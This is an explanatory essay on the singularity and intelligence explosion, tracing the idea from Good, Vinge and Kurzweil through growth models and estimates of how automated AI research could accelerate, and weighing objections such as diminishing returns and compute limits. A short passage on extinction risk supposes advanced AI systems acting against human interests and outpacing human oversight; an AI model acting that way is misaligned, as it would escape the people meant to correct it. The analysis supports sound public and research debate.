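# Does the Singularity Warrant Public Concern? The Case and Its Foundations

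## What the Singularity means and why it is debated now

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress speeds itself up until people can no longer understand or direct it. Most versions of the idea centre on artificial intelligence (AI). Once machines can design better machines, each generation speeds up the development of the next. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues asked in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* whether automating AI research and development could compress years of advances into months or less. They concluded that preliminary evidence suggests it could, and that the stakes call for governments to prepare urgently despite the uncertainty.

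The warning received attention partly because of who signed it. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Those two companies build some of the most capable AI systems. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), *The window for action may close*, a report for the news site The Next Web. Their names are weak evidence about the future, because they chose to sign a warning and so do not represent AI researchers in general, and because some of them work for firms that may gain if the public thinks their products are momentous. Those employees also see what happens inside the firms, which few critics do. The list does show that concern is not limited to outsiders and novelists.

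The word "singularity" no longer has a single meaning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, but he described it as part of one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. Two months later, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, which is a different claim and compatible with Altman's.

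### What people have meant by it

The best-known early use of the term is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human life could not go on as before. Later writers often present the sentence as von Neumann's own, but Ulam was describing the conversation, not quoting him, and did not say who had supplied the image. Ulam's remark included no mechanism or date, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took it to concern ordinary progress going faster, not the creation of minds superior to human ones.

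In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all the later ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

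Good was predicting what happens once a particular machine exists. He did not claim that technology as a whole follows a curve, and his argument does not require growth without limit. His conclusion may not follow, since a better designer may still find each improvement harder than the last. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He suggested it would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

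Chan and colleagues use Good's phrase to mean an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. Good's explosion starts with a machine that beats every person at every kind of thinking. For the acceleration Chan and colleagues describe, it may be enough for AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, even if they still do other things badly. This threshold is lower and somewhat easier to measure, which is one reason the old argument has come back as a practical question.

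Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was the one who capitalized "Singularity", and he gave the idea a different emphasis. In an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he defined the essential event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He thought this could come through AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain, and he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His version is distinctive in claiming that people can see the Singularity approaching but cannot know what lies beyond it. He called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Machines would be very powerful, but hardware would stop improving because engineers could not automate its design, and nothing would ever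 "wake up".

Taken strictly, Vinge's claim rules out forecasts of good and bad outcomes alike, which makes it an awkward basis for public concern, since concern requires some idea of what might happen. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the strict reading with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a weak player who cannot predict any of the moves can often still tell who will win. Vinge himself did not hold to the strict reading, since he named human extinction as one possibility and reasoned by analogy from how people treat animals.

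For the inventor Ray Kurzweil the Singularity is the steep part of a curve that has been rising all along. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described it as a future period in which technological change is so fast and goes so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His case rests on extrapolation. By his estimate the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as 20 years would at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will see something like 20,000 such years. (A smooth doubling every ten years adds up to nearer 15,000, which hardly matters to the argument.)

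In Kurzweil's account, growth rates stay finite, and the curve looks vertical only to people who have not enhanced their own minds. He wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) that progress would "literally get out of our control", but he expected the new intelligence to remain part of human civilisation because people would merge with it. He also rejected the view that nobody can say anything useful about life after the Singularity. Good predicted a chain of cause and effect, whereas Kurzweil predicted timing and magnitude, without a sudden break set off by one invention. The curve alone cannot single out a special date, because an exponential has the same shape everywhere, and the "knee" at which Kurzweil thought it turns explosive moves with the scale of the graph.

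These ideas support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. In the same piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. The forecaster assumes that superhuman minds would not change the trend, which contradicts Good, and that people could predict what such minds would do, which contradicts Vinge.

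### Growth that speeds up

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as when you divide a fixed number by another that shrinks to zero. Whether technology could behave like that depends on how it grows. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its percentage rate is constant, as with savings at fixed interest. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising.

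Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, stressed a further distinction that many models do not make clearly. Some super-exponential processes, called finite-time singularities, reach infinity at a definite date, while others remain finite forever, however fast they grow. The table shows four quantities over five years, each starting at 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Super-exponential, always finite: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on | Finite-time singularity: each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
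|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | infinite |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no value |

The last column uses the timing of a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the research that makes computer chips faster. Each doubling of chip speed then makes these systems work twice as fast, which halves the wait for the next doubling. If the waits are two years, one year, six months and so on, they add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings take place by then.

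The quantity heading for infinity is the smallest of the four for two years and only catches up with the linear one in year 3. Its percentage growth shows where it is heading, rising from roughly 33 to 50 to 100 per cent a year, while the linear quantity's growth slows from 100 to 50 to 33. Anyone watching for an intelligence explosion therefore learns more from changes in the rate of progress than from the level AI has reached.

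Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would become infinite. If a mathematical model has a singularity at some date, the model must stop fitting the world before then. Chan and colleagues call infinite progress in finite time impossible, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The objection that nothing in nature grows to infinity is therefore correct, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which in Chan and colleagues' sense needs only a limited period in which the rate of progress rises steeply. The important question is how far AI improves before it reaches a plateau, which could be far above human ability or not very far above where the explosion began.

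Super-exponential growth is not alarming in itself. Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. If he read the data correctly, computing had been accelerating for most of a century, and societies lived through it. Growth becomes a public problem when it changes things faster than people can respond, and we can't tell from a growth equation whether it will.

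### The case for concern in five claims

To get from a definition of the Singularity to a reason for public concern takes an argument. It runs through five claims:

1. AI systems can take over most or all of the work of AI research.
2. The speed-up that results is stronger than the brakes on it, such as ideas that get harder to find and experiments that need scarce computing hardware.
3. Faster progress in AI spreads into the economy and public life instead of staying inside laboratories.
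4. People and institutions adapt more slowly than the changes arrive.
5. The harm is grave enough, and action taken beforehand can reduce it enough, to justify the cost of acting.

The full case requires all five claims to be true, and a long chain of claims is less likely to hold than it seems. To illustrate, if each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it has about a 3 per cent chance. Some of the harms people fear do not depend on the whole chain, so this result is not the probability of harm.

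The writers who founded the debate did not all accept the same claims. Good took the second claim for granted, calling the explosion unquestionable once an ultraintelligent machine exists. Kurzweil accepted rapid change and its spread through society but disputed the claim about adaptation, arguing that people who merge with their technology can keep pace with it. Vinge disputed the last claim. He thought every advance in automation brings so much economic and military advantage that a country that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". On that view, people can shape the conditions in which the Singularity begins but cannot prevent it. Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about policy. They want governments to see what AI companies are automating, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. This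 disagreement matters because the public would have very little to decide if nobody could reduce the danger.

Concern about jobs does not depend on the first two claims. If AI research stopped accelerating tomorrow, firms would keep deploying existing systems, and a clerk who loses a job to software is no better off if people designed it rather than other machines. The concern does depend on automation spreading faster than workers can find other work, and on some remedy being worth its cost. Vinge listed the automation of "higher and higher level jobs" among the symptoms he expected before the Singularity.

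The argument that an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction depends on more assumptions. AI has to take over its own development, and the speed-up has to carry it well beyond human ability before anyone has learned to oversee such systems. The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, that these systems would act against human interests if nobody could stop them. It does not require AI to transform the economy first, however, because a system could do great damage without doing so. Extinction could also come about more slowly, without an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues treat loss of control as a risk of advanced AI in general, which an intelligence explosion would bring forward and make worse. A convincing refutation of the second claim would therefore weaken the fear of extinction without removing it, and would barely affect the fear of job losses.

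## How AI research could speed itself up

The first two claims in the case for concern depend on a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. Such a loop can speed up, run at a steady pace, or slow down, and economists have an equation that distinguishes the three cases.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of computer chips. It trains an AI system, and its staff give the system part of their research, including writing code, running experiments, and looking for ways to train and run the next system with less computing. Some of this work succeeds, so the next system needs less computing to do the same job, and the company can run more copies on the chips it already owns. The company now has a larger research workforce without hiring anyone or buying more chips, and that workforce looks for the next improvement.

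*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms have already cut the time needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind these improvements.

Chan and colleagues estimate how big an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good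 as an expert researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Nobody knows whether it would. The estimate also assumes that all the chips now serving customers would be used for research.

The loop can also run through hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes AI that writes better software, AI that designs better chips, and AI that works with robots to build more chip factories. These differ mainly in how long an improvement takes to feed back into AI progress. Training a new model takes about three months, and adjusting an existing one takes much less. A new chip technology takes many months to reach factories and be produced in useful numbers, and a new factory takes years to build.

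Davidson and colleagues also expect companies to automate software research first, since it involves no physical work and AI companies have all the data on how their own staff do it. Much of the skill in chip technology belongs to specialists at other firms, who pass it on through apprenticeships. But the slower loops may be stronger. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict, they put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone and about 90 per cent for all three loops together. If the software loop stalled, hardware improvements could still lead to an explosion, though people would have more warning.

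### When the loop accelerates

Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham and colleagues dispute this. In their models, progress can slow down even after AI takes over all of the research. The outcome depends on whether each improvement adds enough research capacity to offset any added difficulty in finding the next one.

The usual way to make this precise is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

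rate of improvement = d × L^a × A^(1−b)

L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing. The constant d is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent a reflects the loss from duplicated effort. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if a is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many. The exponent b reflects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If b is 0, a fixed team improves A by the same percentage every year, and if b is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

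If the number of human researchers is fixed and b is above 0, percentage growth therefore keeps falling. Technology has nonetheless grown exponentially, which Jones attributes to exponential growth in the population and, with it, the supply of researchers.

With AI, the technology supplies its own researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it, so L = C × A, where C is compute. Putting this into the equation gives

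rate of improvement = d × C^a × A^(1+a−b)

If C stays fixed and A doubles, the workforce doubles, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^a. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides percentage growth by 2^b. Together these multiply percentage growth by 2^(a−b), so growth accelerates only if a exceeds b. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if b is larger, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

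Two different numbers describe this threshold, and both are called r. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + a − b. Chan and colleagues use it for a divided by b, which they call the returns to research effort. This is roughly the percentage gain in efficiency from each 1 per cent rise in cumulative research effort. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, Ord's exponent is 1.3 and the returns to research are 2. Both numbers cross 1 where a equals b. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, relate the two by the formula a − b = b(r − 1), where r is the returns to research. The returns alone therefore do not determine the pace. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, they are again 2, but Ord's exponent is only 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency takes 93 per cent as long as the last, compared with 81 per cent in the first example.

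The table shows what the exponent does if the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
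| First ten together | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |
| Time to reach infinity | 41 months | never | never |

In the first column, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take about 41 months in total. A thousandfold gain takes 40 of those months, and in the model all further growth, without limit, happens in the remaining month.

The last column is the counterexample to Good, because every AI system in it designs a better one and improvement never stops, yet each doubling takes longer than the one before. Good's definition of the machine does not guarantee that a mind far beyond ours would change the exponents. A defender of Good could argue that it would, for example by coordinating millions of copies so well that they hardly duplicate any work. That might be right, but it is a prediction about how research works.

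Chan and colleagues do the same calculation with values closer to the evidence, taking a as 1.40, b as 1.01 and the first doubling as 4.5 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, and by Li and colleagues' calculation the equation reaches infinity at 19 months. An a above 1 is odd because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Jones's reading of a as a loss from duplication doesn't allow. If a were 1 and b stayed at 1.01, the loop would fall just short of the threshold, although both values come from the same estimates, so capping a would probably change b. Published estimates of the returns to research lie on both sides of 1, so small choices like this can decide whether the loop passes the threshold.

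### More researchers or better ones

Setting L equal to C × A measures the number of researchers but not their ability. Ord points out that the model therefore describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors cleverer, and the best strategy would presumably combine adding researchers with making them cleverer.

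Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions the simplifying assumption that research depends only on the total amount of labour. This assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper instead models research as many tasks that all need doing. AI progress then has two parts: efficiency, the output from each unit of computing on tasks AI can already do, and capability, the share of tasks it can do at all.

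The loop accelerates only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with very little compute, but people still have to do the rest, and their speed limits progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers.

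This affects Ord's lower bound, which holds if AI can already do every research task. If it can't, efficiency gains alone eventually stop helping, and the simple equation overstates the loop's strength. In the task model, AI never automates all research, but progress can still accelerate without end, provided the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Each time that share halves, the same people can concentrate on half as many tasks, which at least doubles the most research the whole system could do. So even if some part of research always needs a person, that alone does not rule out an explosion.

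Uneven progress could also make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing needed for that process to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues think "growth spurts" of this sort are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. They expect it to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where checking takes many, as in designing a new kind of network.

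### Accelerating without a singularity

Faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a definite date in the equation so far, but Ord shows that this depends on the equation chosen. If the rate of improvement is A × log A instead of A raised to a power, percentage growth still rises forever, but A stays finite at every date. This rule would plausibly apply if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of A. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

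It is very hard to tell the two kinds of growth apart while they are happening. If the A × log A rule starts at A = 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take 7.0, 5.0, 3.9 and 3.2 months, compared with 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 and 3.0 in the table column that reaches infinity. The second, third and fourth doublings are therefore faster under the rule that never reaches infinity. By 41 months, when the other model reaches infinity, this rule has multiplied efficiency by about 800. Someone who measured progress for the first two or three years could not tell which process they were in. Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation.

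His more important correction is that improvements take time to feed back. The equations above assume that they do so immediately, but real improvements arrive in steps. Ord calls the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build the generation time. A singularity requires infinitely many steps in a finite period, so generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. Halving each one, as in Solomonoff's model, is more than enough. If the first generation takes six months and each later one is only a tenth shorter than the one before, the total is still finite, at five years. But if the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the times still shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

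How much each generation improves hardly matters to this result. If every generation takes three months, a system that squares its efficiency each time still has a finite efficiency on any given date. But even ever smaller gains would produce a singularity if they added up without limit and the generations shortened fast enough.

Li and colleagues prove a matching result for the Jones equation. If an improvement always takes the same time to reach the automated workforce, there is no singularity, whatever the values of a and b. Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values for a and b, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. An AI that had become a thousand times more efficient than at the start would be a million times more efficient about six months later, and a trillion times about six months after that. No real system would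 follow this curve for long, but something other than the delay would have to stop it.

The proof applies only if every improvement passes through the delay. AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and directs its work, in seconds, and the proof doesn't cover such instant changes. Ord expects these quick loops to run out of improvements soon unless the model itself also changes. That seems right for today's systems, but it is an engineering judgement rather than a mathematical result.

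He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum, an intelligence explosion would have several phases. Suppose each generation is 50 per cent more efficient than the last. While people do the research, a generation takes a year, so efficiency grows by 50 per cent a year. As AI takes over, generations shorten and growth becomes super-exponential. If they cannot get shorter than a month, growth becomes exponential again, at about 130-fold a year. Eventually the possible improvements run out and efficiency levels off. This could happen far below the limits of intelligence, because a particular type of network, or the available training data, may allow only limited improvement.

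If AI efficiency grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, progress would be accelerating, but that would not be enough to show a singularity. It would be more informative to know how long each generation took and how much shorter the next could be. Ord suggests that it may be worth requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### When a measure goes to infinity

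All of this treats A as a single number, and the choice of number matters. Chess programs seem to improve linearly on the Elo scale, which is used to rate players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs improve exponentially if you measure their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The scale can therefore affect whether AI progress counts as super-exponential. It matters much less to whether progress is heading for a singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does so on the same date.

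There are exceptions, and Ord uses them to show that a measure can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One example is the average number of tasks a system completes per failure. A system that is 99 per cent reliable fails once in 100 tasks, and one that is 99.9 per cent reliable fails once in 1,000. At 100 per cent it never fails, so the measure is infinite, although the system has only become fully reliable at those tasks.

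One of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the "time horizon", behaves somewhat like this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of tasks in the test, however long they were. That would be a great achievement with large economic effects, but the system might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing. A steep rise in time horizons is therefore stronger evidence of automation than of an intelligence explosion.

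### A reproduction number for AI

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop much as epidemiologists describe an outbreak. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI is how much a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. It counts only gains that survive testing and make it into the next system. If the number is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away.

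The condition is close to the one Cunningham and colleagues derive from economics, but the epidemic comparison shows some things that are hard to see in the Jones equation. The number can cross 1 without AI reaching any particular level of ability, and at first the change may look like ordinary progress. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however much money or computing a company adds. The number can also fall below 1 again as improvements become harder to find.

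Measurements inside a single company could fail to show that the industry has crossed the threshold. If each gain at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and, through published papers or staff who change jobs, 0.4 at the other, then each laboratory alone is below 1, but together they are at 1.1. Burtsev's model therefore gives a reason to measure the whole industry. Nobody has yet measured the quantities that determine this number, and the paper's scenarios use illustrative values.

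### Why a finite speed-up could be enough

The feedback loop can produce a great deal of progress even if it is too weak to sustain its own acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it still is. It would therefore be a mistake to relax because a singularity is unlikely, or even because a turns out to be smaller than b. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but AI far beyond human ability still arrives 22 years sooner than the 96 years assumed without the feedback.

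The Jones equation shows why. Automation closes the loop, but it also makes the research workforce much bigger. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, so that the loop is too weak to accelerate progress. If automation makes the workforce 100 times larger, research immediately speeds up tenfold, and then each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 per cent longer than the one before. If doublings take a year today, the next ten would take about 17 months instead of ten years. After the initial jump, progress would keep slowing, but it would stay faster than today's for more than a decade. This example assumes that nothing else holds the research back, such as a shortage of computing for experiments. Davidson and colleagues therefore allow for an intelligence explosion in which progress jumps to a much higher speed and never accelerates again.

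Ord, who did the most to show that singularities are hard to reach, makes the same point about danger. If AI sped up research tenfold and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does at the human pace. Each new system companies released would be a bigger jump in ability over the last, and society would have less chance to learn from one system's problems before the next arrived. A company six months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to five years of progress at today's pace. If a government needed two years to pass a law on AI, 20 years of progress at today's pace would happen in the meantime.

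## What could slow or stop the acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human-level general intelligence. He disputes the claim that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. His objections include most of the obstacles to acceleration that economists have since tried to measure.

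### Who has to prove what

Thorstad argues that long periods of accelerating growth are unusual, so the singularity claim starts with a low probability and its defenders need strong evidence to raise it. He thinks the two best-known philosophical defences fall well short of providing it. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer although his abilities differed only a little from an average person's. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

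Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a model in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. According to Harris, who summarised Thorstad's paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, part of Bostrom's case rests on the mistaken belief that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months, when in fact the effort had grown enormously.

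Thorstad also points to world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model implied that population would become infinite by 2026 if the acceleration continued. The forecast he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion. This is a good reason not to assume that growth will keep accelerating just because it has so far, but it is a weaker objection to an argument based on a specific mechanism whose strength researchers have tried to measure.

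One answer to Thorstad is that his target is too extreme. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophical critics, concedes that the most dramatic scenarios are highly improbable, but argues it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI enough to matter for safety. The intelligence explosion Chan and colleagues describe is also much weaker than the hypothesis Thorstad rejects. Even if he is right about the most extreme outcomes, weaker forms of self-improvement could still be a problem for the public.

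Thorstad's argument that intelligence lags far behind hardware has held up worst. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. Chan and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The gains in chess were also measured in Elo, a logarithmic scale on which exponential improvement looks linear.

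A reader of Harris's summary asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would satisfy Thorstad. One answer is the returns to research, which people can in principle measure beforehand.

### Harder ideas against more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are warier and live deeper. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found the same pattern in many industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimate that aggregate research productivity halves about every 13 years, a figure that *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites against forecasts of rapid transformation.

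Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them. That seems right, but the loop only requires the research workforce to grow faster than the difficulty does.

Research productivity can fall steeply even when the returns to research, r, are far above the threshold of 1, as happened with computer chips, Thorstad's main example. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about every two years, for about 21 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, so r was about 5. Effort here means spending on equipment as well as people, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of equipment.

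Thorstad does not claim that diminishing returns settle the matter, and he notes that many models predicting a singularity already include them. In the discussion of Harris's summary, a defender of Thorstad's paper added that anyone can overcome diminishing returns by assuming stronger growth, which is why the paper asks for evidence. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) rates the objection as weak for growth in the whole economy, partly because growth could explode even if AI did not affect the pace of technological progress.

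In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. They fitted the Jones equation to the history of each field, using gains in training efficiency as the output and the number of different people publishing papers in the field as a proxy for research labour. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

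When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The table shows why the answers vary so much by applying this shortcut, with logarithmic growth rates, to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected for the leading AI companies.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in research effort per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (main training phase only) | 2-fold (staff, low estimate) | 1.6 |
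| 3-fold | 3-fold (staff, high estimate) | 1.0 |
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold (AI chips) | 0.9 |
| 10-fold (all of training, highest estimate) | 3-fold (staff, high estimate) | 2.1 |

The rows all use published numbers and fall on both sides of the threshold. Research effort includes both staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues would weight each by its share of spending, but the companies have not published those shares.

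The historical estimates probably overstate what researchers could achieve without more computing power. AI research advanced while computing power was growing very fast, and some of the best ideas need scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, some of the gains attributed to researchers would disappear. Other errors make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training phase, and more capable AI could add more to research than a headcount implies.

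The equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether from one thousand to two thousand or from ten million to twenty million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if the work can be divided into useful pieces, done at the same time, and recombined. It still predicts that automated research will probably produce an explosion.

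Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get the values of a and b in their 17-month calculation. Reaching ten times today's pace assumes full automation and no other obstacle. At that pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The result is sensitive to the gap between a and b, which is 0.39 here. At that gap, efficiency must rise about 370-fold for the pace to become ten times faster. With a gap of 0.2, it must rise 100,000-fold, which takes about two and a half years. With a gap of 0.1, it must rise ten-billion-fold, which takes five years. All three cases have r above 1 and count as acceleration, but the last may require more improvement than is possible.

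### How much room there is

Thorstad expects physical limits to end any fast growth. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them makes circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, since AI will meet computational and physical limits.

A system could improve forever without becoming much more intelligent. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the example of a system in which each generation's gain is half the size of the last. The gains add up as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, so the system never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. The sum is correct, but the height of the limit is what matters, and the low limit in this example is only an assumption.

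Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI takes over the research, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The range is wide because nobody knows much about the limit. A tenfold speed-up would use up fewer than three orders of magnitude if the gap between a and b is 0.39, but ten if the gap is 0.1. A strong loop would therefore cause most of what people worry about long before it reached the limit, while a weak one might run out of improvements first.

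Individual parts of the work can have much lower ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, so that efficiency can at most double.

### Chips for experiments

AI research needs computing power as well as thought, because many ideas that look good fail when tested. If millions of automated researchers had to share today's chips for their experiments, they might not get much more done than human researchers do now.

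The answer depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 when the two substitute easily and below 1 when each is of little use without the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and a must exceed b. If σ is below 1, compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. But then human researchers could have set off an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

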